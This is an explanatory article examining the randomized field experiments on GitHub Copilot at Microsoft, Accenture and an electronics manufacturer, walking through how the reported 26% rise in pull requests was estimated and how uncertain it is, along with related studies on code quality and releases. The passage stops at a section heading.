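# The GitHub Copilot field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm

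## The three experiments and what they counted

Between September 2022 and December 2023, three companies gave randomly chosen software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as the developer types. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the records of 4,867 developers and estimated that those who started using the tool completed about 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.

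The experiments took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue). The economists studied whether AI raises the output of skilled workers in their ordinary jobs. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory-style tasks. Some came from workplaces, including a study of customer-support agents whose productivity rose 14% with an AI assistant, but access to the tool in those studies was not assigned at random, so other differences between users and non-users could have produced part of the gain.

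The laboratory benchmark for programmers is a trial of Copilot reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork and asked each to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They gave 45 of them Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else they liked, including web search. Each programmer was timed until their code first passed all twelve automatic tests, and pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The estimate is imprecise because so few people finished, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects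 that fit the data, runs from 21% to 89%.

The 56% figure from the laboratory is a cut in time, while the 26% figure from the field is a rise in output, so the gap between them is wider than it looks. Someone who needs 71 minutes instead of 161 could do about 2.3 times as many such tasks in a day, an increase of about 126%. There is good reason to expect a smaller gain at work, because the server task was small and self-contained, with a clear specification and tests already written, whereas an employee works on a large shared codebase and spends much of the week on things other than typing code. If coding takes up a third of someone's week and a tool halves that time, it frees a sixth of the week, and some of that may go to meetings.

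### Copilot as it was, and the path of a code change

GitHub developed Copilot with OpenAI, released a technical preview in June 2021 and opened it to the public in June 2022, a few months before Microsoft's trial began. The underlying model was trained on a large body of public code on GitHub. The version in these experiments was an autocomplete tool inside the code editors developers already used. When a developer began a line or wrote a comment in plain English describing what the next few lines should do, Copilot suggested a continuation that the developer could accept, edit or ignore. This could save developers from searching for a standard snippet, but they still had to check the suggestions, which could contain mistakes.

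A developer adding a feature to an existing product works on her own copy of the code and saves her progress in small steps called *commits*. Every so often she runs a *build*, an attempt to compile the code into a working program, which either succeeds or fails. When the feature is ready, she opens a *pull request*, asking to merge her changes into the main code. Colleagues, often more senior ones, review it and may ask for revisions. Once they approve, the changes merge.

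Each step leaves a timestamped record, which is largely why economists like to study programmers. Demirer told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the daily output of a manager or a salesperson is much harder to measure. Cui and colleagues used pull requests as their main measure of completed work and commits and builds as supporting measures, assuming that both rise with the amount of work done. They also recorded the build success rate, the share of builds that compile. The electronics manufacturer supplied data only on pull requests.

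The amount of work in a pull request varies between firms. Before the trials, control-group developers at Microsoft made about 11 commits for every pull request, and those at Accenture made about 20. Cui and colleagues say Accenture has a low count of pull requests because its changes go into clients' live code, where errors are more serious, so each change passes through several rounds of review. Since firms differ in this way, they express every effect as a percentage of the firm's own baseline. A higher count does not necessarily mean that a developer is more productive.

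### Three designs

Microsoft ran the first experiment, enrolling 1,746 people in the first week of September 2022. They were mostly in the United States and ranged from entry-level developers to managers. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random 50.4% of them. It randomized 616 people individually and the other 1,130 by team, with an average team size of 6.2, so teammates in the second group all got the same assignment. Randomizing by team makes the estimates somewhat less precise, because teammates' output tends to move together and a team of six therefore provides less information than six people randomized separately. Microsoft emailed the treated group an invitation to sign up that described Copilot as a way to be more productive. It gave them no instructions about workload and told the control group nothing.

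The Microsoft trial ended earlier than planned. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, awareness of AI coding tools grew and people in the control group began asking for Copilot. Some teams were building AI products and had a practical reason to want it. Microsoft opened access to everyone in April 2023, though a February 2025 draft by Cui and colleagues gives the end date as 3 May. Ten members of the control group had obtained Copilot by then. They remain in the control group for the analysis, which makes the difference between the groups slightly less clear but preserves the random assignment.

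Accenture's trial was much smaller, and the company promoted Copilot more actively. The trial began in the last week of July 2023 with 320 developers in several Southeast Asian offices. Accenture assigned developers individually, with 61.3% in the treatment group. Besides receiving the email, the treatment group could attend an online training session on installing and using Copilot, and Accenture asked managers to encourage their teams to adopt it. The control group got access in December 2023, as planned.

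Accenture had first started a similar trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. Microsoft then failed to log some of the usage data, so there is no record of who in that control group used Copilot before October. Cui and colleagues exclude the abandoned trial from their main estimate and report it in an appendix.

The electronics manufacturer planned to give Copilot to all 3,054 of its participating developers and randomized only the date. The registry entry *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024) describes 432 teams split across six rollout weeks, with about 16% of the teams gaining access each week in September and October 2023. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison for teams already invited. This works only until the last teams are invited, about six weeks after the first, because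 no control group remains after that.

The figure of 4,867 developers is what remains after exclusions:

- From Microsoft's 1,746, Cui and colleagues dropped 208 people who were not software developers, 16 who had switched organizations and one who had adopted Copilot before the start, leaving 1,521.
- Accenture's raw file held 369 people. Of these, 49 had no outcome data (hence the 320 above) and four more had left the company, leaving 316.
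- At the manufacturer, 24 people had Copilot before their invitation date, leaving 3,030.

The firm where the random difference in access lasted only weeks supplied 62% of the sample, so the total sample size is a poor measure of how much we can learn from the experiments.

### How many developers took up the offer

Developers who were offered Copilot did not have to use it. Cui and colleagues count a developer as having *adopted* the tool from the first recorded use onward, even if the developer later stops using it. For the early months at Microsoft, where they lack detailed usage data, they count registration as adoption.

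Only 8.5% of the treated group at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks after the company emailed them, perhaps because many never read the email. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, and within two weeks take-up had reached 42.5%. This timing made the trial less informative, because most of the treated group didn't have Copilot for most of the trial, and the control group got access soon after that changed. By January 2024 the gap had narrowed, with take-up at 75.6% in the treated group and 64.0% in the control group.

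At Accenture, where developers received training and managers supported the tool, adoption rose quickly and levelled off above 60% within a month or two. In April 2024, after the trial had ended, adoption was 69.4% in the treatment group and 24.4% in the control group. Adoption at the manufacturer climbed during the rollout and then flattened. Across the three firms, about 30 to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, even though it ran inside software they already used.

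### Why the counts are so noisy

Pull requests are rare and uneven. The table gives the control groups' pre-trial averages at Microsoft and Accenture, and the equivalent figures for the manufacturer. The standard deviation measures how widely the weekly counts vary around the average.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per week | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
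| Standard deviation | 1.49 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Share of developer-weeks with at least one | 37% | 13% | 34% |
| Largest raw count in a single week | 892 | 70 | 876 |

The average developer at Accenture completed one pull request every seven or eight weeks, or fewer than three over the whole trial. Even at Microsoft, nearly two-thirds of developer-weeks had no completed pull requests. These counts are low partly because the samples include senior people who write little code.

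At the other extreme, some weeks have almost 900 pull requests from one person. Nobody writes and submits that many by hand, so automated scripts are a likely explanation, though Cui and colleagues do not give one. Because a few such weeks could dominate an average, they show the distribution with counts capped at the 95th percentile, replacing any higher value with the one that 95% of observations fall at or below. The modest standard deviations in the table suggest that its figures also use capped counts.

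This spread increases an experiment's *standard error*, which measures how far an estimate would typically be from the truth through chance alone. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose one compared the 755 treated and 766 control developers at Microsoft over a single week. The standard error of the difference would be

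1.49 × √(1/755 + 1/766) ≈ 0.076 pull requests,

or about 9% of the average of 0.86. The confidence interval would then stretch some 18% either way. Now suppose Copilot really does raise adopters' output by a quarter. With 8.5% of the treated group using it, the group's average goes up by about 2%, which is invisible against that much noise. With 42.5% using it the rise is about 11%, and one week would still usually miss it. The same sum for Accenture's 193 treated and 123 control developers gives a standard error of over 40% of the average.

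The real analysis has more statistical power than this because it uses many weeks of data and compares developers with their own earlier records, though Microsoft's team-level assignment reduces that power. The basic difficulty remains, which is why a study with nearly five thousand participants can still have too little power.

Random assignment produced similar groups on the main outcome, pull requests. Before the trials, the treated and control averages differed by 0.01 or less at all three firms. The groups were less alike in two other respects. Accenture's treated developers were already making 3.64 commits a week, against 2.56 in the control group, and 61% of Microsoft's treated group were junior staff, against 55% of its control group. Comparing each developer with their own past removes fixed differences like these, but it cannot rule out that the groups would have changed differently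 even without Copilot.

### Who ran the trials, and how the paper developed

The companies designed and ran the experiments to decide whether to buy or roll out Copilot, and then shared the data. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation was ad hoc. How long each firm could withhold Copilot from a control group depended on whether its managers would accept the delay.

Two of the six authors, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the tool. The others were at Princeton, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Microsoft also collaborated on the trials at the other two firms. Peng and Demirer had worked on the laboratory study with two GitHub employees. Random assignment limits how much an interested party could bias the result, but researchers still choose which outcome to put first and how to weight the data.

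Researchers normally register a trial before it starts and name the outcomes they will test, so that they can't choose them after seeing the results. Peng registered this study on 7 October 2024, after all three trials had ended and the result was public. The entry lists six primary outcomes, including pull requests, without ranking them. In the authors' favour, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an earlier preview of the project covering 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture, already used pull requests as its headline measure. It reported increases of 13 to 22% at Microsoft and 8 to 9% at Accenture, depending on the method. These were statistically significant only when the authors gave more weight to periods in which adoption differed between the groups.

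*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* included the manufacturer's data by September 2024, when InfoQ (2024), a software news site, reported on a version with 4,867 developers and an increase of 26.08%. Both numbers stayed the same in the 2025 drafts and in the version published in 2026 by the journal *Management Science*, which also offers the replication files. The abstract in the drafts acknowledged that each experiment is noisy, and the published one adds that results vary across experiments.

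## How the 26% estimate was made and how uncertain it is

The companies chose at random which developers to offer Copilot, but developers decided for themselves whether to use it, so there are two effects to measure. The *effect of being offered access*, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in output between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, whether or not they used Copilot. The *effect of adoption*, or local average treatment effect, is the change in output among developers who started using Copilot because they were offered it. The 26% figure is an estimate of the effect of adoption.

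The calculation starts from the offer of Copilot, which was random. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who sign up for a new coding tool may be keener programmers or about to start a project with a lot of coding.

### From the offer to adoption

Cui and colleagues estimate that being offered access to Copilot raised pull requests at Microsoft by 3.91% in the first 29 weeks, before many developers in the control group began using it. The standard error is 3.83, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4% to 11%, so the data are consistent with either a small decrease or a moderate increase.

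Because most sign-ups came late, the *adoption gap*, meaning the share of the treated group using Copilot minus the share of the control group, averaged only about 0.18 over those weeks. If the offer did nothing for people who ignored it, the whole 3.91% must have come from that 18%, and their own output must have risen by much more:

3.91% ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22%

Cui and colleagues report 22.19%, with a standard error of 22.02. The division increases the standard error in the same proportion as the estimate, so it makes the result no more certain. The estimate is about one standard error from zero both before and after the division.

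Ferman and Tecchio (2023) list the standard conditions for this kind of calculation in *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument*. The offer must be random, it must change how many people adopt, and it must not discourage anyone from adopting. These three conditions are easy to accept here. The fourth, that the offer changes output only through adoption, is harder to check. Microsoft's promotional email might have led some recipients to work harder or try ChatGPT instead. A developer who never used Copilot might also have got less done because her teammates sent her more code to review.

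Dividing by a gap of 0.18 magnifies any such side effect. An email that raised output by 1% on its own would add almost six percentage points to the estimated effect of adoption. There is no evidence that the email did this, but the trial couldn't have detected an effect so small.

### The regression and its weights

The main analysis uses a regression on weekly data for each developer, which Cui and colleagues write as

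y<sub>it</sub> = βD<sub>it</sub> + μ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i completed in week t. D is 0 until the developer first uses Copilot and 1 from then on. μ, a *developer fixed effect*, captures each person's usual level of output, and γ, a *week fixed effect*, captures anything that affects everyone in the same week, such as a holiday. ε is all remaining variation. The goal is to estimate β, the number of extra pull requests a week that come from adoption. Dividing β by the control group's average before the trial gives the effect as a percentage.

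Fitting this equation directly would mix the effect of Copilot with differences between developers who chose to use it and those who didn't. Cui and colleagues therefore use the random assignment as an *instrument*, a source of variation in adoption that is unrelated to who wanted the tool. Two-stage least squares first predicts adoption from assignment, then relates output to the predicted adoption. This follows the same logic as the division above, and the fixed effects remove some of the noise.

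The control groups later got access to Copilot, which makes its effect harder to estimate. By April 2024, when Microsoft's data end, the company's treatment and control groups differed much less in adoption. A week in which both groups use Copilot about equally adds noise but almost no information about its effect. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each week by the difference in adoption between the groups. Dropping the later weeks instead would have required a somewhat arbitrary cut-off and discarded the information those weeks still contained.

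The idea comes partly from *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation* (Coussens and Spiess, 2021), which weights individuals by how likely the offer is to change their behaviour. The paper also shows why a small gap in adoption makes the estimate much less precise. In a simple case, the variance of the estimate (its squared standard error) is proportional to 1/α², where α is the share of people whose adoption depends on the offer. When α is 0.18, a trial needs about 31 times as many participants to be as precise as one in which everybody complies.

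Weighting by week cuts the standard error of the Microsoft estimate from 24.82 to 12.88, about as much as nearly quadrupling the data would. It also raises the estimate from 10.53% to 27.38%. If Copilot's effect was constant, both figures estimate the same effect and differ only by chance. A difference this large is quite possible with a standard error of 25.

If the effect changed over time, the weighting also affects which period the estimate mostly reflects. Weeks like those in March 2023, just after Microsoft's reminder emails, count most because the gap was large then, but many users were still new. The effect could have grown later if the tool improved or people learned to use it better. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect separately for the first three months after adoption and for later months. Both estimates were about 32%, but with standard errors of 18 and 22 points, they could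 have detected only a very large difference.

The weeks after the control group gained access pose a subtler problem. Ferman and Tecchio show that when adoption is permanent and the gap in adoption between the groups shrinks, the effect on some late adopters is subtracted in the calculation. Suppose that in some late week 76% of the treated group and 64% of the control group use Copilot, and that the treated users are all experienced and gain 10%, while the control users are all new and gain 20%. Output is then up 7.6% in the treated group and 12.8% in the control group. Dividing the difference by the adoption gap of 0.12 gives an estimated effect of −43%, although Copilot helped everyone who used it. If gains grew with practice instead, the same calculation would overstate them.

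Weighting by the gap reduces the influence of such weeks but doesn't remove it. The 29-week estimate of 22% largely avoids the problem because almost nobody in the control group had Copilot by then. Its fairly close match to the weighted figure is mildly reassuring, but its standard error is much larger.

### Combining the three firms

These are the weighted estimates of the effect of adoption on pull requests at each firm:

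| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38% | 12.88 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 17.94% | 18.72 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54.03% | 42.63 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 26.08% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. To get a more precise answer, Cui and colleagues take a *precision-weighted average*, in which each firm counts in proportion to one divided by its squared standard error. For Microsoft that is 1/12.88², or 0.00603. The same sum gives 0.00285 for Accenture and 0.00055 for the manufacturer, for a total of 0.00943. Each firm's share of the total is its weight, so the average is

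(0.639 × 27.38) + (0.303 × 17.94) + (0.058 × 54.03) ≈ 26.1%

and its standard error is 1/√0.00943, or about 10.3.

The weights have little to do with the number of developers. The manufacturer supplied most of the sample but gets 6% of the weight because its rollout was short. Accenture supplied about 6% of the sample but gets 30% of the weight because its average adoption gap was around 0.5 in the first 21 weeks, compared with 0.18 at Microsoft.

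The estimated gain is modest in absolute terms. Developers in Microsoft's control group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, so a rise of 27.38% is 0.24 more a week, or about one extra a month. The confidence interval runs from about one extra a year to about two a month. At Accenture, where the average was 0.13 a week, the estimated gain is roughly one extra pull request a year.

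Precision weighting is the best way to combine the results if Copilot had the same effect at all three firms. If the effects differed, the average gives the most weight to the firm with the least noisy trial, so it doesn't estimate the effect on developers in general. The estimates range from 18% to 54%, but the standard errors are so large that three trials would usually differ at least this much even if the true effect were the same at every firm, so the data can't show whether the effects really differed.

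Other research suggests that Copilot's true effect could have differed among the three firms. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity and attributed 99% of the variation among them to real differences between studies. It therefore used a random-effects model, which allows each study to have its own true effect, and found a moderate average gain.

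Using data from Microsoft and Accenture only, Cui and colleagues also estimate that adoption increased two supporting measures, commits by 13.55% (standard error 10.0) and builds by 38.38% (12.55). The confidence interval for commits includes zero. The interval for builds does not, largely because builds rose by 92.40% at Accenture, compared with 23.19% at Microsoft. Accenture's commits fell by 4.48%, which is well within the noise.

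### How much the figure depends on choices

The researchers did not preregister weighting by week or averaging by precision, so it is worth checking how other reasonable choices would change the result.

| Estimate of the effect of adoption on pull requests | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: assignment as instrument, weeks weighted by adoption gap | 26.08% | 10.3 |
| Same, without weighting the weeks | 18.73% | 15.1 |
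| Microsoft and Accenture only, before the control groups adopted | 20.16% | 14.37 |
| Preferred method, adding the abandoned Accenture trial | 21.34% | 9.92 |
| Difference-in-differences | 6.24% | 1.72 |

All five estimates are positive, but the confidence intervals for the second and third include zero, so the claim that the experiments demonstrate a gain depends heavily on the weighting. The method is meant to extract more information from the same data, so I would not call this a flaw.

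 It does mean that the strength of the evidence depends on accepting one particular estimator.

The 26% estimate may also be too high. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so only an estimate above about 20% would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 10%, any significant estimate would be at least twice that.

The average also depends on how the firms are weighted. A slide version of *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, dated October 2024, weighted the three firms equally and reported 30.66%, with a standard error of 14.42. Weighting the later estimates equally would give about 33%. In the slides, Accenture's effect was 8.69% with a standard error of 4.37, while in the later paper it was 17.94% with a standard error of 18.72, for almost the same number of developers. Weighting the slides' figures by precision would have given Accenture about 91% of the weight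 and produced an average of 11%. The later figures replaced these, but the comparison shows how much a precision-weighted average depends on getting each standard error right.

Accenture's first trial, cut short by layoffs, produced the only negative estimate for pull requests: −39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, and Cui and colleagues analyse the 204 developers who remained. These developers had been completing fewer than one pull request every ten weeks, so a few more or fewer could change the estimate a lot. The estimates for commits (43.04%) and builds (12.33%) were positive but also very imprecise.

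Cui and colleagues fill the gap in the usage data by assuming that nobody in the control group used Copilot before October 2023. They call the resulting estimate conservative because some control developers may already have been using the tool. If so, the assumption makes the adoption gap look too large and pulls the estimate towards zero, which doesn't explain why the estimate is negative. Leaving the trial out of the main result is defensible given the missing data. Including it lowers the combined figure to 21.34%, with an interval of about 2% to 41%.

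The lowest figure comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how adopters' output changed with how other developers' output changed over the same period. This estimate is far more precise because it uses every adoption, including those in the control groups after access opened. It assumes that adopters' output would have changed in the same way as other developers' if they hadn't adopted Copilot. The estimate would be too high if developers signed up at the start of busy coding projects, and could be too low if they signed up during lulls, when they had time to try new tools.

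The results by firm are a reason for caution. The method yields 7.63% at Microsoft, 1.70% at the manufacturer and 52.65% at Accenture. Accenture's figure drops to 22.54% under a Poisson model, which is designed for counts like these. The experimental estimate has a sounder basis, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect of just over 6%.

### Which effect matters to a manager

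A manager deciding whether to buy Copilot can offer it to developers but may not want to force them to use it, so the effect of being offered access is useful to know. It includes developers who never try the tool, and estimating it doesn't require assuming that the offer works only through adoption. Cui and colleagues combined data from Microsoft and Accenture from before the control groups adopted Copilot and estimated this effect at 4.66%, with a standard error of 3.56 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about −2% to 12%.

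Cui and colleagues argue that the effect of adopting Copilot may be a better guide than the effect of being offered it. The effect of an offer depends on how many people accept it, and unusually few did early in the Microsoft trial because Copilot was not yet well known. Coding assistants have since spread quickly, so a forecast based on those months would be too pessimistic. Cui and colleagues add that a firm that pays only for actual use would care about the gain per user.

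Both arguments are reasonable, and a manager could combine them by multiplying the effect per adopter by the share of developers she expects to adopt the tool. If 75.6% adopted it, as Microsoft's treated group eventually did, a 26% gain per adopter would average about 20% across everyone offered the tool. This assumes that people who adopt later gain as much as those who adopted during the trial.

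The 26% estimate describes developers whom the offer persuaded to use Copilot, and they could gain more or less than the average developer. Cui and colleagues suggest that junior developers might be more likely to read a company email and also have more to gain. But people who write little code might have more time for such emails, and an autocomplete tool would help them less.

The way each firm promoted Copilot could also affect who adopted it. Microsoft's emails left the decision to developers, so those who signed up may have expected to benefit. At Accenture, some may have signed up to please their managers, which could help explain the lower estimate there. Adopters include people who tried Copilot once and gave up, which also lowers the estimates. Developers who never tried it don't contribute to the estimate, so it can't be used to predict the effect of making the tool compulsory.

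## Whether more pull requests mean more productive developers

The experiments counted pull requests, but a firm buying Copilot wants to know whether its developers get more done. The count answers that only if four things are true:

1. Within a firm, a pull request represents a fairly stable amount of work.
2. Copilot doesn't change how much work goes into each one.
3. The quality of the code doesn't fall.
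4. More code leads to more finished software.

### A fairly stable unit

Cui and colleagues argue that organizational norms keep the scope of pull requests fairly stable within a firm. At Microsoft, for instance, each pull request has to pass automated tests and review. Reviewers would soon object if a developer began submitting changes ten times the usual size.

Random assignment makes this assumption easier to satisfy. If a firm moved towards smaller pull requests during a trial, the treated and control groups would both make the change, and the difference between them would stay about the same. The comparison is misleading only if Copilot itself changes the size of pull requests.

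### Whether Copilot made pull requests smaller

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raise this objection to earlier field studies. They point out that AI can lead developers to split one task into several pull requests, or to write longer code that does the same thing. Either would raise a common measure of output without any more work getting done. In their own trial, they fixed the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, then measured how long the tasks took.

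Longer code doesn't add pull requests by itself, though it might if reviewers ask for large changes in smaller pieces. Splitting the same work into more pull requests could inflate the 26% estimate more directly. Cui and colleagues could have tested for this at Microsoft, where they knew how many files each pull request touched and used that number to adjust a measure of quality. Their June 2025 draft doesn't estimate whether that number changed.

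The estimated 13.55% rise in commits covers only Microsoft and Accenture, where pull requests rose by about 24% on a precision-weighted average. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 9% fewer commits per pull request, as one would expect if pull requests had become smaller. This evidence is indirect and weak. Each estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and in Accenture's abandoned trial the estimates moved the opposite way, with commits up and pull requests down. Developers may also commit less often when Copilot writes several lines at once.

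*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a much larger study, tested directly whether engineers were splitting their work into more pull requests. All three authors work at Microsoft, and the study followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks between February and December 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it, adjusting for time spent in coding software and in a web browser. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks with at least 165 Copilot interactions (suggestions, prompts or acceptances) than in weeks with none.

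If engineers were splitting the same work into more pull requests, the extra ones should mostly be small. Heilman and colleagues counted pull requests separately by the number of files they touched. The increase was largest for those touching seven or more files, at 11% in light-use weeks, 47% in moderate-use weeks and 70% in heavy-use weeks. In case engineers had shifted to easier work, they also removed pull requests that changed only configuration files or documentation. The increase in the rest was larger than the increase in all pull requests, at 58% in heavy-use weeks.

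This is evidence against the simplest kind of splitting, but engineers could still be splitting larger changes. An engineer who divides a 20-file change into two 10-file changes produces two large pull requests instead of one. By 2025 Copilot could also edit several files on request, so a change might touch more files without accomplishing more. Copilot was an autocomplete tool in 2022 and 2023, and may have affected pull requests differently then.

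Engineers also chose when to use Copilot, which creates a problem that no adjustment to the data can fully solve. Suppose an engineer spends one week writing routine code for a well-specified feature and the next hunting for an obscure bug, working the same hours in both. In the first week she types more, sees more suggestions and completes more pull requests, all of which could happen even if the suggestions were useless.

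Heilman and colleagues ran several checks for this sort of problem. Using Copilot in Word, Outlook and other office software was almost unrelated to an engineer's pull requests, so weeks of general enthusiasm for AI don't explain the result. An engineer's use of Copilot for coding predicted only 1 to 2% more pull requests from teammates, which makes a team-wide deadline an unlikely explanation. Neither check rules out easier tasks or a burst of motivation in particular weeks. The researchers acknowledge this and say that only a randomized experiment could settle the question, but that Microsoft can't practically run one now that Copilot is so widely used. The earlier field experiments used random assignment but report no direct measure of size.

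### Whether quality fell

Cui and colleagues didn't have access to the code itself, so for Microsoft they used records from code review, again expressing effects as percentages of the baseline. One of the measures below is merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes clash and someone has to reconcile them.

| Effect of adoption at Microsoft | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers who approved | 9.88% | 3.28 |
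| Chance of at least one approval | 6.87% | 4.08 |
| Comments received | 22.65% | 28.07 |
| Merge conflicts | 7.52% | 50.16 |
| Merge conflicts per file | −9.50% | 23.92 |
| Hours from submission to merging | −7.02% | 25.27 |

Only the approval result is clear. On average, 60% of a pull request's reviewers approved it, so the estimated increase is about six percentage points. One of six measures can look significant by luck, but this estimate is three standard errors from zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

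Reviewers may have approved a larger share of pull requests because the code was better, but smaller pull requests are also easier to approve, and busy reviewers may look less closely. The approval rate can also be calculated only for weeks in which a developer submitted a pull request. If Copilot changed who submitted work and when, the two groups' pull requests could differ in other ways despite the random assignment.

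The data show no clear change in comments, conflicts or completion time, but they can't rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval for comments runs from about −32% to 78%. None of these records would include a fault that customers found six months later.

The evidence from Accenture is less favourable. Adoption lowered the build success rate by an estimated 17.40%, with a standard error of 7.12. Before the trial, about 51% of the control group's builds succeeded, and a drop of that size would lower the rate to about 42%. At Microsoft, the estimated change in the build success rate was −1.34%, with a standard error of 4.23.

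A lower build success rate doesn't necessarily mean the finished code is worse. The number of builds at Accenture rose by 92%, and Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then compiling to see whether they worked. A failed build does little harm if the developer fixes the error before submitting the code. But a developer who only keeps trying until the code compiles may understand it less well, and code that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

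GitHub had earlier presented the Accenture results as good news about quality. In GitHub's *Research*, a blog post from May 2024, the company reported 84% more successful builds and took this as a sign of better code. It later referred to "improved success rates", which is a different claim. The number of successful builds depends on how many builds developers run as well as on the share that succeed:

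| | Builds | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Copilot | 100 | 51% | 51 | 49 |
| With Copilot | 192 | 42% | 81 | 111 |

In this illustration, which uses the estimates from Cui and colleagues, successful builds rise by 59% while failed builds more than double. GitHub's figure of an 84% rise in successful builds probably comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, because GitHub also reported 8.69% more pull requests, which matches the top of the range for Accenture in *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. GitHub also reported a 15% rise in the share of pull requests that merged. That is a more relevant measure of quality than the number of successful builds, but GitHub's post gives no margin of error, and Cui and colleagues report no equivalent figure for Accenture.

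### From code to finished software

Even good code is useful only once it becomes part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effects of AI tools from lines of code to *releases*, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish. Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff also co-wrote the field-experiment paper.

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 developers who work in public on GitHub. The autocomplete sample consists of people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Each subscriber was matched with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier and never adopted any of the tools. They did the same for adopters of later *coding agents*, which write and edit code in response to a request while the developer supervises. As a check, they studied Docker, a tool without AI that packages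 a program with everything it needs to run. The table gives the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 12% |

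With both kinds of AI tool, the gains are much smaller at the stages closer to finished software. Agents that work without supervision broadly follow this pattern, but they increase the number of pull requests more than the number of commits because they open pull requests themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a *weak-link* model, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. Each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to build. If Copilot triples the amount of code but reviewers have no more time, much of the extra code waits for review.

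The model's key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort. At zero it can't do so at all. Demirer and colleagues chose the value that best fits the autocomplete results, 0.25, along with a second value that gives the previous stage's output three times the weight of human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, output at the next is then multiplied by

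(0.75 × A<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

A 228% rise in lines of code means A is 3.28, and the formula gives 1.54, a 54% rise in files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives a 30% rise in commits, and repeating the calculation gives rises of 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These figures are fairly close to the estimates in the table. If A were infinite, output at the next stage would still rise by only 59%, because human effort would limit it.

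Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to match these same results, so the close fit is weaker support than it appears. They also assume that developers don't use the time they save on coding to do more review. If developers did, the bottleneck would ease.

The Docker column is a bigger problem. Docker's estimates are higher than autocomplete's for files, pull requests and releases, and they narrow in a similar way. Demirer and colleagues say the non-AI tools have much smaller effects at every stage, which is true in comparison with agents. Docker isn't a clean comparison, because it may well help people publish software, and some who adopted it in 2025 may also have been using AI. Still, some of the narrowing may come from the measures themselves or from people adopting tools at the start of busy periods.

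METR's objection also applies here, because AI may simply make code longer. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer code can't explain a gap between commits and releases. They add that splitting work into smaller commits or pull requests would inflate those counts and hide some of the narrowing. Average lines per commit didn't fall after adoption, which is modest evidence against splitting.

With autocomplete, most of the drop in the gain between lines of code and releases occurs before the pull request. Pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so the number of pull requests is a much better guide to finished software than the number of lines. It is a poorer guide with supervised agents, where pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%.

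A company-wide rollout could also create a bottleneck in code review that the field experiments would have missed. At Microsoft, fewer than half of the treated group were using Copilot when the control group got access, and many of their colleagues weren't in the trial at all. Any extra reviewing therefore added little to each reviewer's work. If everyone submitted a quarter more pull requests, reviewers would have a quarter more to read.

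### Whether the two studies agree

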